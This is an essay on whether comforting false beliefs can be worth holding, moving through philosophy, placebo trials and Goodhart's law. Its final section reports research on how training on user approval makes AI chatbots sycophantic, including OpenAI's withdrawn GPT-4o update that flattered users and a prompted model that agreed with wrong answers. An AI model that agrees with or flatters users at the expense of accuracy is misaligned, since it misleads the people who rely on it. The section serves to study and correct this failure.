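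Experiments give this suggestion only partial support. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) asked 1,714 people to recognise patterns, some of which could lead to an electric shock or a loss of money. People were worse at recognising the patterns that threatened them, especially when the patterns were ambiguous. Larger rewards for accuracy helped only when more effort could make the pattern clearer, so higher stakes do not always correct an illusion. People showed no wishful thinking when they could only gain money, so they may distort their beliefs mainly to relieve anxiety. This result fits poorly with Brunnermeier and Parker's model, in which people also exaggerate their chances of good things because they enjoy looking forward to them.

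### Whether credulity becomes a habit

All these harms come from acting on the false belief. Clifford thought the harm to the believer's character was greater. He wrote that a thief may do little harm by taking someone's money but still makes himself dishonest, and that a man who believes something without enough evidence likewise makes himself credulous. Clifford feared that a society of such people would "lose the habit of testing things".

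The simplified formula can take account of this. Suppose that a bias of *b* in one comforting belief causes a bias half as large in twelve other beliefs that bring no comfort. The total cost is then

*b*² + 12(*b*/2)² = 4*b*²

With *k* still at 2, the best bias and the net gain both fall from 1 to 0.25. The habit removes most of the benefit, but a small illusion is still worth having. Clifford could rule out every comforting falsehood on these grounds only if some of the other errors resembled the walker's, where even a slight mistake does great harm.

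The philosopher Allen Wood has more recently defended a similar view, that people should believe only what the evidence justifies, and only as firmly as it justifies. He argues that breaking this rule corrupts people, because they learn to make excuses for themselves and to be dishonest in public debate. He also thinks it damages their self-respect, since they fail to treat themselves as rational beings.

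Lane replies that nobody has produced evidence of such corruption. Some false beliefs, including positive illusions and faith in placebos, seem to be wrong only in limited ways and to stay separate from a person's other beliefs. For example, someone may know that the number 13 is harmless and still pay more for a room on the fourteenth floor than for one on the thirteenth. Lane also argues that self-respect may require some false belief, because it requires some self-esteem, and people who see themselves most accurately tend to have little self-esteem.

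Lane's second argument is weaker now because it relies on depressive realism, which larger and more careful experiments have failed to find. Lane's first argument is better, but it mostly shows that Wood has not proved his case. For example, a hotel guest who avoids the thirteenth floor has little reason to defend his superstition, since it costs him only a few dollars and nobody is likely to argue with him.

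Lane also mentions work by the philosopher Alfred Mele that supports Wood. According to Mele, people who deceive themselves notice welcome facts more readily and look for confirmation, which can give them further false beliefs. Parents who refuse to believe that their son takes drugs may remember the evenings when he seemed well. If money goes missing, they may wrongly suspect the cleaner. Lane accepts that, if Mele is right, one false belief can lead to a chain of others.

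Credulity may move from one subject to another rather than grow with use. Lane suggests that societies obey a principle of "conservation of credulity", and points out that France has 40,000 professional astrologers and 36,000 Catholic clergy, whose number has been falling. If so, people who gave up one comforting falsehood would tend to take up another, and Clifford's advice would achieve little. But a single count of astrologers does not show that their number rose as the clergy's fell, let alone that former churchgoers were consulting them.

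### Falsehoods that need defending

In *Dark Side Epistemology* (2008), Yudkowsky describes a different way for error to spread. He argues that anyone who wants to deceive a well-informed person has to lie about many particular facts, about the general laws that connect them, or about how to reason. He thinks that people who deceive themselves end up doing the same. Suppose a man believes there is a dragon in his garage, and a friend asks for evidence. If he answers that beliefs about dragons don't need any, he has adopted a bad rule to protect one false belief, and he may go on to apply the rule to other beliefs.

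Yudkowsky does not think every mistake has this effect. A mistake does no lasting damage if the person drops it once he discovers it. The danger comes from a belief he thinks he has to protect. Smith might start by deciding that one bad scan was blurred. After the next, he might decide that radiologists are often wrong, and later that doctors are gloomy people whose advice he can ignore. By then he may also be ignoring Jones's advice about pain relief, which has nothing to do with whether he will be cured.

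A falsehood needs more protection when more evidence could contradict it. Denying evolution requires rejecting a great deal of biology, but a widow who wrongly believes that her husband was thinking of her when he died will probably never encounter evidence against it. In Yudkowsky's own example, he imagined picking up a pebble from a driveway and telling a geologist that it came from a beach. He suspected that the geologist would know better, but a geologist then pointed out that most driveway pebbles do come from beaches, so nobody could tell the difference.

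Yudkowsky's argument therefore applies strongly to Smith, who has regular scans, and hardly at all to the widow. Clifford would have objected to her belief too, because he thought believing without evidence made people credulous, whether or not anybody challenged them.

### False beliefs that bring knowledge

A false belief might also help someone learn. Lisa Bortolotti calls such a belief epistemically innocent if nothing else available would help as much with fewer drawbacks. Latham explains that Bortolotti has in mind the legal defence of justification, which may protect someone who knocks a man out to stop him from seriously harming himself.

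Latham borrows an example from the philosopher Katherine Puddifoot. In 2014, women made up 13% of the UK's science workforce, so anyone who knows this will be better at guessing whether a scientist is a man or a woman. But the associated stereotype can distort judgments about individuals. An employer reading a woman's application for a neuroscience job may remember that she took a year off and forget her time at a prestigious university. If she makes mistakes in a talk, he may conclude that she doesn't know the subject, when he would have assumed that a man was distracted. Puddifoot argues that thinking of men and women as equally common in science would prevent such errors and could leave the employer with more accurate beliefs overall.

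The employer probably doesn't need a false belief to judge the applications fairly. He could ask a colleague to remove the names, or read the applications as if half of all scientists were women, accepting the claim without believing it. Latham cites research suggesting that people who know about a real difference between groups tend to stereotype automatically, so acceptance may not be enough. But removing the names works whatever he believes. And if he believed that women already made up half of all scientists, he would see no reason to ask what was keeping them out.

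Bortolotti's conditions are easier to meet when a person cannot revise her beliefs. Jane, the depressed woman whose boyfriend bought her a present, may have mistaken kindness for guilt for so long that she can no longer see it differently. Believing that he acted out of guilt keeps her view of herself consistent, but that view can still be wrong. The belief would help her gain knowledge if anxiety would otherwise have stopped her from thinking clearly about anything else. That benefit would have to be weighed against the fact that the belief hides her boyfriend's love from her.

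Smith's false hope could also help him learn, if without it he would be too frightened to read about his illness or talk to Jones. But what he learned would soon threaten the hope. Even if he gained some knowledge, Berker would deny that this justified the belief, just as a research grant does not justify the scientist in believing in God. Epistemic innocence is better understood as a reason not to take the belief away before offering him something better.

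### How to find out whether self-deception spreads

There is little direct evidence on whether self-deception spreads from one belief to others. In Engelmann and colleagues' experiments, people misread threatening patterns more often than other patterns, so wishful thinking did not make them equally careless about everything. This supports Lane's claim that such errors can be insulated. But the experiments were brief, and Clifford worried about a habit that might take years to develop.

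Lane proposes comparing people who see themselves accurately because they are mildly depressed with people who have the usual illusions, to see which group is more corrupt and which has more self-respect. The comparison would be hard to interpret, because depression affects conduct and self-respect in other ways. It would be better to create the illusions at random. Researchers could give all volunteers mixed evidence about their own abilities, then have a randomly chosen half spend a few minutes each day for a year thinking only about the flattering part, while the others spend the same time thinking about all of it. Telling volunteers a flattering lie would not work, because a researcher's word is good evidence and Clifford was concerned with people who believe without it.

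At the end, the researchers would test how well both groups judged claims unrelated to their abilities, such as whether a set of figures supported a news report. They would also show half of each group a new, less flattering result, and ask everyone how far they trusted tests of ability in general. If Clifford is right, the first group should have become worse at judging the unrelated claims. If Yudkowsky is right, members of that group should do worst after seeing the new result, and should start by rejecting tests they used to trust. Lane would expect little difference between the groups except in their opinions of themselves.

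Researchers could look for evidence in ordinary life that avoiding one unwelcome truth teaches people to avoid others. They could follow people at risk of Huntington disease and compare how often those who avoid the genetic test and those who take it skip unrelated checks, such as blood pressure measurements. If those who avoid the test skip more checks from the start and the gap never widens, they probably just dislike bad news. If the gap grows over the years, avoiding the test may be teaching them to avoid other checks too.

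## What a measure of success that ignores truth would select

People who avoid a medical test often feel better for a while, so a survey that measured only how they felt would count avoiding the test as a success. It would score their belief that they are healthy the same whether or not the belief was true. Standards that ignore truth have the largest effects when people use them to choose between treatments, teachings or ways of thinking.

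### Stich's Genie

The philosopher Stephen Stich made the best case for a measure of success that ignores truth. He had read psychologists' experiments in which bright people reasoned badly, and he wanted to know what would count as reasoning better. In *The Fragmentation of Reason*, a summary of his 1990 book of the same name, Stich (1991) imagines a Genie who offers to change how we form beliefs. One change would give us more true beliefs and fewer false ones. He predicts that most of us will not find this offer especially tempting once we see clearly what truth is.

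Stich treats a belief as a state of the brain that we match with a proposition, and the belief is true if the proposition is. If someone believes that Thales drank water, we match the "water" part of the belief with H₂O. We could instead match it with "H₂O or XYZ", where XYZ is some other liquid, and call the belief TRUE* if Thales drank either. Stich thinks we use our matching scheme rather than one of the countless others largely by historical accident. He concludes that true beliefs are no more valuable in themselves than TRUE* ones. He also denies that true beliefs are always the most useful. In an example from the book, a man correctly believes that his flight leaves at 7:45, catches it, and dies when it crashes. He would have lived if he had thought the flight left an hour later.

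The example depends on hindsight, because a man who always thought his flights left an hour later than they did would miss the safe ones too. The argument about TRUE* doesn't help anyone defend comforting falsehoods either, because Smith's belief that chemotherapy may well cure him is false whatever we take the word "water" to refer to. In *Pragmatic Reasons for Belief*, Reisner suspects that Stich has had less influence than one might expect partly because his main argument relies on controversial claims about reference and truth.

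Stich's own proposal doesn't need that argument. Kornblith (1993), in *Epistemic Normativity*, quotes his method for comparing two ways of thinking, which is to work out the expected value of each, counting only what the person values for its own sake. Stich's examples are health, happiness and the well-being of one's children. Kornblith grants that this makes it obvious why people should care about the result. By contrast, Stich (1991), in *Evaluating Cognitive Strategies*, observes that he could learn to rate beliefs by their agreement with some culture's sacred text and still not care how they scored. Stich's proposal also implies that a way of thinking may be good for one person and bad for another who values different things. Labinaz (2016), in *Questioning Stephen Stich's Epistemic Pragmatism*, criticises both this relativism and Stich's refusal to make truth the main goal.

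Although Stich gives truth no value of its own, his standard depends on the facts much more than a survey of feelings does. If a mother values her son's health, her false belief that he is well scores badly when it keeps him from seeing a doctor. A survey would record only that she was calm. But anyone applying Stich's standard has to measure health and happiness, and the easiest way is usually to ask people how they feel.

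### Remedies and shams

Wechsler, Kelley and colleagues (2011), in *Active Albuterol or Placebo, Sham Acupuncture, or No Intervention in Asthma*, measured both how asthma patients felt and how well their lungs worked. They recruited 46 people with mild to moderate asthma who responded to albuterol, a drug that widens the airways. Each patient was to come in twelve times, and on three visits each received an albuterol inhaler, an inert inhaler, fake acupuncture or no treatment, in random order. The researchers measured how much air the patient could force out in one second, repeated the test every 20 minutes for two hours, and asked for a rating of improvement from 0 to 10, which they converted to a percentage. The 39 patients who finished had these average results:

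| Treatment | Measured improvement in lung function | Improvement patients reported |
|---|---|---|
| Albuterol inhaler | 20.1% | 50% |
| Placebo inhaler | 7.5% | 45% |
| Sham acupuncture | 7.3% | 46% |
| No treatment | 7.1% | 21% |

Compared with no treatment, albuterol increased reported relief by 29 points and the placebo inhaler increased it by 24, or 83% as much. Albuterol increased lung function by 13 points and the placebo by only 0.4, or 3% as much, a gain that could easily be chance. The patients' ratings of the two inhalers did not differ significantly. Albuterol may have felt slightly better, but to have an 80% chance of detecting so small a difference between two separate groups, researchers would need about 360 people in each. If they measured lung function instead, they would need fewer than ten in each.

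A clinic that chose treatments by patients' ratings could therefore easily replace albuterol with an inert inhaler, especially since albuterol makes some people shaky. Its patients would go home feeling better, but their airways would be about as narrow as if they had received no treatment. In a serious attack, feeling better could lead them to delay getting help.

This was a small pilot study of short-term relief. Wechsler and colleagues devised the rating scale themselves, and it gave patients no way to report feeling worse. They also did not ask about symptoms before each treatment, so some patients may have had little breathlessness for albuterol to relieve. But they cite a trial of 610 people with asthma in which an optimistic description of a placebo improved the symptoms patients reported without improving their lung function. They recommend relying more on objective measures, but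 note that emergency visits and quality of life may matter more to patients than a breathing test.

### Rival myths with similar results

Theories can be compared by the same measure too. In "The Effectiveness of Symbols", an essay in *Structural Anthropology*, the French anthropologist Lévi-Strauss (1963) discusses a song that healers of the Cuna people in Panama sing during difficult births. In the song, a power called Muu, which forms the child in the womb, has captured the mother's soul, and the healer sends spirits into her body, past monsters, to win it back. Lévi-Strauss argues that the song cures the mother by giving her a story in which her pains make sense. He says it "does not matter" that the monsters aren't real, because she and her society believe in them.

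Lévi-Strauss adds that sick people in modern societies do not recover when someone explains that germs caused their illness, although germs exist. If we scored explanations by how much better patients felt on hearing them, explanations that blamed monsters would score higher than those that blamed germs. Germ theory does good mostly when other people act on it, such as by washing their hands before they deliver a baby.

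Lévi-Strauss compares the shaman with a psychoanalyst. In his view both lead the patient to live through a myth, but the shaman supplies one from tradition, while the analyst listens as the patient builds one from her own past. Many analysts would object that the events their patients remember really happened, and that relatives can sometimes confirm them. Lévi-Strauss asks whether the cure depends on the events having happened.

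He also tells the story of Quesalid, a Kwakiutl man from the Vancouver region who trained as a shaman to expose the profession. Quesalid learned to hide a tuft of down in his mouth, bite his tongue, and spit out the bloody tuft as the sickness he had sucked from the patient. Shamans of the neighbouring Koskimo people spat only saliva. When their method failed on a sick woman, Quesalid tried his, and she declared herself cured. He knew that he had made the "sickness" himself, but judged by results he was the better healer. Later, he defeated an older shaman in a healing contest by succeeding with patients the man had failed to cure. The older shaman begged him to say whether the thing in Quesalid's hand was real or made up.

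Relief alone may be enough for the patient. Sigmund Freud, however, wanted his successes to support his theory. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum reconstructed Freud's reasoning in *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (1984) and called it the Tally Argument, after Freud's remark that an analyst's suggestions succeed only if they "tally with what is real" in the patient. In outline, the argument is:

1. Patients recover lastingly from a neurosis only if they gain correct insight into its unconscious causes.
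2. Only psychoanalysis can give them this insight.
3. Psychoanalytic patients do recover lastingly.
4. Therefore, the insights that psychoanalysis gives them are correct.

Grünbaum objected that people also recover under rival therapies and without therapy. Freud conceded in 1926 that some of his patients' improvement would eventually have come without treatment. If patients can recover after false insights, or without any insight, the first premise fails. Grünbaum also argued that patients may produce the memories their analyst expects, so their agreement with an interpretation does little to confirm it.

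A recovery is evidence for a theory only if it would have been less likely had the theory been false. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio

P(recovery | theory true) / P(recovery | theory false)

Suppose that 60% of patients would recover if their analyst's theory were true and 55% if it were false. Someone who gave the theory a 50% chance of being true should, after seeing one patient recover, raise that only to 0.60/1.15, or 52%. If both figures were 60%, she should not change her estimate. A score that doesn't depend on truth is equally likely whether the belief is true or false, so a high score is no evidence of truth. Lévi-Strauss thought the comparison with shamans could help confirm the validity of psychoanalysis. By Grünbaum's reasoning, the comparison should weaken the case for psychoanalysis, since the shaman's successes would support belief in Muu just as well.

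### Whether the success is real

Lévi-Strauss may also have been wrong about what the song achieves. He described the cure as purely psychological and wrote that the shaman neither touches the woman nor gives her any remedy. Mjönes (2010), in *Shaman, Psychoanalyst or Obstetrician*, points out that Lévi-Strauss used an edition without the last third of the song, although the complete text came out in 1953, five years before the essay appeared in his book. In the missing part, the healer gathers plants to stop the bleeding, the midwife twice says that the disease is winning, and the child comes down only in the final verses. Even the part Lévi-Strauss read includes the line "The diseases are not healed at once".

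Mjönes thinks the healer removes a stuck placenta by hand. In the song, the spirits enter in single file and later march four abreast, much as a hand goes in narrow and then spreads its four fingers to free the placenta. This reading depends on an uncertain translation, and the song does not record what happened to any particular woman, so it cannot show that the hand or the herbs saved anyone. But the reading leaves Lévi-Strauss with no good evidence that words alone did.

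To find out whether the song saves lives, someone would have to compare women who heard it with similar women who received the same physical care without it. Learning that belief in the song is comforting would not help. The claim that a belief has good effects needs the same kind of evidence, even if we score the belief itself by its effects. If we judged that claim by its effects too, "the song saves lives" would score well in any village that found it reassuring, even if every mother died.

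Kornblith develops this objection with the example of someone choosing between two toasters. To weigh their costs and benefits, she has to work out what each toaster will do, know what she wants, and calculate correctly. If she thinks in whatever way produces the happiest beliefs, she will pick the toaster she would be happiest to believe is better, and it may burn her toast. Kornblith concludes that anyone who wants anything has a practical reason to value accuracy. He allows that other qualities matter too, since a perfectly accurate calculation is little use if it takes too long.

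Stich could reply that burnt toast makes people unhappy, so a way of thinking that promoted happiness would produce accurate beliefs about toasters. This is a good answer, but it concedes that successful thinking has to be accurate about most practical matters. Kornblith expects Stich to say instead that the calculation doesn't need truth, because some alternative such as TRUE* might work. But the alternative would help the shopper only if it gave her roughly as much information about toasters as the truth would.

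The objection has less force against a single exception than against a whole way of thinking. A widow who wrongly believes that her husband was thinking of her when he died can still choose a toaster sensibly. But the argument requires whoever approves the exception to judge its effects by evidence. A person could apply a standard that ignores truth at every level without contradiction, as the woman with heart disease did when she adopted a soothing estimate of her own risk. That person would then have no way to find out which beliefs did any good. Miščević (1991) makes a related point about the judgment that truth is worthless. If the truth of that judgment had good consequences, truth would not be worthless.

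### Changing the judge

When a score depends on people's opinions, one can raise it by improving what they are judging or by influencing the people themselves. Suppose that each hour a clinic spends on treatment adds 1 point to its patients' health and 1 point to its ratings, while each hour spent charming them adds 2 points to its ratings and nothing to their health. At first, every clinic divides its time equally. A clinic that works 10 hours then gets 5 points for health and 15 for ratings, and one that works 20 hours gets 10 and 30, so ratings are a perfect guide to health. If the government starts to pay clinics by their ratings, a 10-hour clinic earns the most by spending all its time on charm. Its ratings then rise from 15 to 20, and its contribution to health falls from 5 to zero.

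Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. The ratings tracked health only because of how the clinics happened to divide their time, and paying for ratings gave the clinics a reason to divide it differently.

A milder version of the problem arises even if no clinic changes its behaviour. Suppose that a rating is the sum of health *H* and charm *C*, which vary independently between clinics along bell curves. If the government picks a clinic whose rating is well above average, the share of its lead that it can expect to come from health is

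Var(*H*) / (Var(*H*) + Var(*C*))

where Var, the variance, measures how widely clinics differ. If they differ equally in both respects, half of the lead comes from health. If charm has three times the standard deviation, the share is 1/(1 + 9), or a tenth. Picking the top clinic then mostly means picking the most charming one. The same can happen wherever approval decides what survives, including when developers use it to train AI systems.

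A clinic can raise its satisfaction score by charming patients, which at least pleases them, but also by losing the unhappy ones. If 60 of its 100 patients are satisfied and 30 of the other 40 leave before the survey, the score rises from 60% to 86% although nobody feels any better. The clinic can also raise the score by teaching patients to expect less, as Plato's farmers might learn to do from the myth of the metals.

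In his reply to critics, Stich discusses the extreme case, in which the Genie offers to change our desires so that the world as it is satisfies more of them. He compares this to Stoicism, or perhaps Buddhism, and says that for most of us it is "not even tempting". He can consistently refuse if he judges the offer by what people value beforehand, even though the change would score very well on a survey of satisfaction taken afterwards.

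People sometimes have good reason to change what they want. Smith might be wise to stop longing for next summer and start caring more about this week. But he would be choosing that for himself, and could weigh what he was giving up. If the people whose work he is rating change his wants instead, they gain from his lower standards even if he does not.

### Where a measure can leave truth out

Defenders of such measures can answer that some goals are purely psychological. In an editorial about the asthma trial, reported by the medical news site MDedge, the anthropologist Daniel Moerman argued that patients' own reports are the right measure for conditions that consist of symptoms. This seems right for much chronic pain. *Highlights from the 2013 Science of Placebo thematic workshop* describes a German trial of 1,162 people with long-lasting low back pain, in which acupuncture worked almost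 twice as well as drugs and exercise, and fake acupuncture worked about as well as real. The patients on drugs and exercise knew they were not getting needles, so disappointment may explain part of the gap. But politeness probably does not explain all such reports of relief, because in brain-scanning experiments, people who thought an inert cream was a painkiller reported less pain from heat and also showed less activity in regions that process pain.

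If the only aim is to reduce pain, fake needles that reduce it as much as real ones deserve the same score. That score would not support acupuncturists' theories about where the needles should go, and a doctor would first need to check that a tumour or a fracture was not causing the pain. Asthma is different because the patient also needs her lungs to work better, and she may not be able to feel whether they do. According to *Study Examines the Placebo Response in Patients With Asthma*, a US health agency's account of the trial, treatment should both improve lung function and relieve distress. Patients' reports measure only the relief well. Even where relief is all that matters, a high score for a deceptive treatment doesn't justify the deception if an honest placebo would do nearly as well.

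Another reply is that some practices, such as music, games and most festivals, make no factual claim. A lullaby that sends a child to sleep is a good lullaby even if its words about the moon are false. The same holds for a religious service if those taking part treat the story as a story. The reply fails when people rely on a claim in deciding what to do. A midwife might sing the Cuna song to keep a frightened woman company, but if she sings it instead of stopping the bleeding, she is relying on the claim that it works. The same problem can arise in psychoanalysis. A patient may find it a relief to remember that an uncle mistreated her, but it matters to the uncle whether the memory is true.

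Stich's defenders might also hope that success will go with truth in the long run, since true beliefs are usually useful. William Lycan, a critic Stich replied to, thought natural selection could hardly have done better than to give us ways of forming beliefs that tend towards truth. Stich doubted that it had done this very well, but agreed that the question was empirical and that neither of them had much evidence.

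Success is most likely to track truth when mistakes have quick and obvious effects on the people who choose what to believe. A sailor who is wrong about where the rocks are will soon find out. Success is a much less reliable guide when people get better or worse for many reasons and judge a treatment by how they feel. Quesalid's contests gave patients and onlookers repeated chances to compare healers, and they came to prefer the bloody tuft. Western medicine had far longer to improve in this way, but according to the workshop report, it had only about a dozen effective drugs in 1930, after more than two thousand years in which doctors and patients had watched treatments seem to work.

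## How training on user approval can reward agreement over accuracy

A clinic that earned more for better ratings would have to discover for itself that charm improves its ratings. Companies that make AI chatbots train their systems directly on people's ratings, so the systems learn this automatically.

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict how a passage will continue. A model with only this training can write fluently but makes a poor assistant, so developers then train it on examples of good answers, and after that on people's judgments of its own answers. If people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, this last step can make the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment.

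### From raters' choices to a trained model

Suppose Smith tells a chatbot that his chemotherapy will probably cure him, and asks for help planning next year. One possible answer congratulates him and starts on the plans. Another gently explains that chemotherapy does not cure lung cancer that has spread. Developers show pairs of answers like these to raters, who pick the one they prefer. The developers then fit a reward model, a second program that scores answers by how likely people are to prefer them. In a widely used method, the Bradley-Terry model, the scores *r*₁ and *r*₂ of two answers have to satisfy

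P(raters prefer answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

If raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time, the odds in its favour are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so its score must be ln 1.5, or about 0.41, higher than the other answer's. The score is the same whether raters chose the answer for its accuracy or its cheerfulness.

Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that it gives higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what happens when this step works perfectly. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for this kind of training.) The trained model gives each answer with a probability proportional to

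original probability × e^(*βr*)

where *β* is the strength of the optimisation. A higher *β* means that the scores count for more and staying close to the original model counts for less.

Suppose the original model agrees with Smith 30% of the time, all agreeing answers share one score, and all corrections share another. Training at strength *β* multiplies the initial 30-to-70 odds of agreement by 1.5 to the power of *β*. The model then agrees 39% of the time at strength 1, about 76% at strength 5, and about 96% at strength 10. A modest preference among raters can therefore make the model agree almost always, because training consistently favours the higher-scoring answer rather than matching the raters' 60-40 split. If the raters had preferred the correction by 60 to 40, training at strength 5 would have cut agreement from 30% to about 5%.

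Real answers vary in score, so Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia prove a more general result. Let *p* be the original rate of agreement, *m*₁ the average of e^(*βr*) among agreeing answers, *m*₀ the average among corrections, and *m* the average among all answers. Then training changes the rate of agreement by

*p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *m*

If corrections score zero, training at strength 1 in the example raises agreement by 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 / 1.15, or 9 percentage points. Agreement with a false claim rises whenever *m*₁ is greater than *m*₀, meaning that agreeing answers are overrepresented among the highly rated ones. The increase also depends on *p*(1 − *p*), which is small when the original model rarely agrees. If the original model had agreed with Smith only 1% of the time, training at strength 5 would have raised this to only 7%.

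Because the formula averages e^(*βr*) rather than the scores, a few very high-scoring answers can outweigh all the rest. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 99 out of 100 agreeing answers score 0 and the other, which is unusually charming, scores 5. Agreeing answers score much lower on average, and training at strength 1 reduces agreement slightly, from 30% to 28%. At strength 2, agreement rises to 93%, nearly all of it the charming answer, so a developer who had tested only the model trained at strength 1 would have missed the problem.

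### Whether real reward models favour agreement

Raters might prefer an agreeing answer because it sounds more supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, who cite this finding, conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. A hired rater, unlike Smith, has no stake in Smith's recovery. Nobody has yet tested the conjecture in their framework.

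Researchers tested how often reward models favour agreement by taking factual questions and adding a mistaken suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The corrections had the higher average score on most questions, but the agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30% to 40%. On those questions, the reward models would have pushed a language model towards the user's error.

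Next, they used a simple substitute for training, in which a model writes several answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Choosing from more answers made agreement more common on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and rarer on the others. This is partly because they had used reward scores both to sort the questions and to pick the answers. But they had sorted the questions using a different model's answers, so the bias at least carried over from one model to another. A model also agreed with users' mistakes more often after full preference training than before it.

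Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a false claim. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is ln(*m*₁/*m*₀)/*β*, or zero if *m*₁ is no greater than *m*₀. In Smith's case it is ln 1.5, the same as the advantage that raters had given to agreement. The trained model would then agree with him 30% of the time at any strength, making it no more or less honest than the original model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia prove that this correction changes the rest of the model's behaviour as little as possible. They did not test it, but they cite a 2024 experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

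The penalty requires a program that can recognise agreement, which is difficult when an answer endorses a claim only through what it emphasises or leaves out. A model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Developers would also have to know which claims are false, which is feasible for trivia questions with known answers. But the corrected reward would then no longer be independent of the truth.

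### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, three days after finishing its release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One of several changes in the update was a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can press after an answer. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, attributed the model's answers to too much focus on short-term feedback and described them as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

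Before the release, a small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the users' response in deciding to release it. The user trial also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Because OpenAI was using approval both to train the model and to check the result, a model that had learned to win approval was likely to pass. The company has since said it will hold back a model over problems of this kind even when user trials look good.

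OpenAI had combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, so this was not a controlled experiment. The company described its explanation as an early assessment and published no figures showing how much the thumbs data contributed. Still, users were rating answers to their own questions, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia expect that arrangement to be the worst.

### Four versions of one model

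Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured accuracy and approval for four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. The versions differed only in their system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. The objective version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement and to keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason, while staying respectful. The baseline version had no special instructions. The soft version was instructed to be supportive and to criticize only very gently, and the hard version was instructed to agree even when that made it less accurate.

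Naveed and Fain tested each version's general knowledge, then gave it questions on which a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer. They also gave each version 1,591 disputes, each told once from each side, and counted how often it cleared the narrator of blame both times. The last two columns of the table come from their studies of real users.

| Version | General knowledge | Accuracy under pressure | Cleared both sides | Discussions in which users changed their opinion | Gain in writing score (out of 5) |
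|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 19.4% | 36.1% | 0.34 |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% | 24.6% | 37.7% | 0.29 |
| Soft | 53.6% | 44.7% | 40.7% | 35.7% | 0.32 |
| Hard | 53.6% | 8.7% | 62.7% | 38.9% | 0.24 |

The versions had about the same knowledge, so the large differences under pressure came from their instructions. Even the baseline version was fairly sycophantic. On three sets of opinion questions, its answers matched the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. When users said they really liked a piece of work, the baseline's feedback became more positive in 95% of comparisons, excluding ties, compared with 65% for the objective version.

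In the first user study, 200 people each discussed content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics with one randomly chosen version. On five-point scales, the objective version averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the hard version. It averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 for satisfaction and 4.26 for trust for the baseline version. After statistical adjustment, users rated the objective version significantly less respectful and less satisfying than each of the other three, and significantly less trustworthy than the baseline.

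The baseline did not differ significantly from the soft and hard versions on any of these ratings. A company that chose by satisfaction would therefore reject the objective version and have little reason to prefer the baseline to the hard version, even though the baseline was 59.6% accurate under pressure and the hard version was 8.7% accurate.

The four versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions or in how much their confidence changed on average. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% of those with the baseline, but the overall comparison of the four versions narrowly missed significance after Naveed and Fain corrected for the number of tests. People who talked to the objective version also moved further towards disagreeing with the statement they discussed. Since the statements were matters of opinion, this does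 not mean that they moved towards the truth.

In the second study, 198 people each drafted two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They got feedback on each draft at least twice from their version of the model, and revised it. People with the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 to 9 for the others, though only the difference from the soft version was significant. Another language model graded the emails with no information about which version had helped. The emails improved in every group, and their final quality did not differ significantly between groups. The confidence intervals make it unlikely that any version's effect on quality differed from the baseline's by more than about 0.2 points out of 5.

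These null results are evidence that a more sycophantic assistant doesn't always do worse work. But the tasks were short and the emails were easy, and Naveed and Fain cite other studies in which sycophantic conversations made people's views more extreme and more certain.

The ratings do not show that people prefer false answers to true ones. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions with a simulated user, but measured approval in discussions of opinions with real people. Their instructions also changed tone and agreement together, so people may have disliked the objective version's tone rather than its disagreement. Researchers could separate the two by having people ask the same factual questions of four assistants, one for each combination of tone (warm or neutral) and response to mistakes (correcting or accepting them). If warm corrections earned as much approval as warm agreement,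 developers could in principle have both approval and accuracy.

### Warmth without ratings

However, making a model warmer may itself make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real chatbot conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve their meaning and factual accuracy. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies, without ratings or a reward model. On questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, the warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than that of the original models.

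The difference grew to about 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to about 12 when the user expressed sadness. Someone like Smith, who is both frightened and mistaken, may therefore be especially likely to get a wrong answer from a warm model. The difference shrank to about 5 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it.

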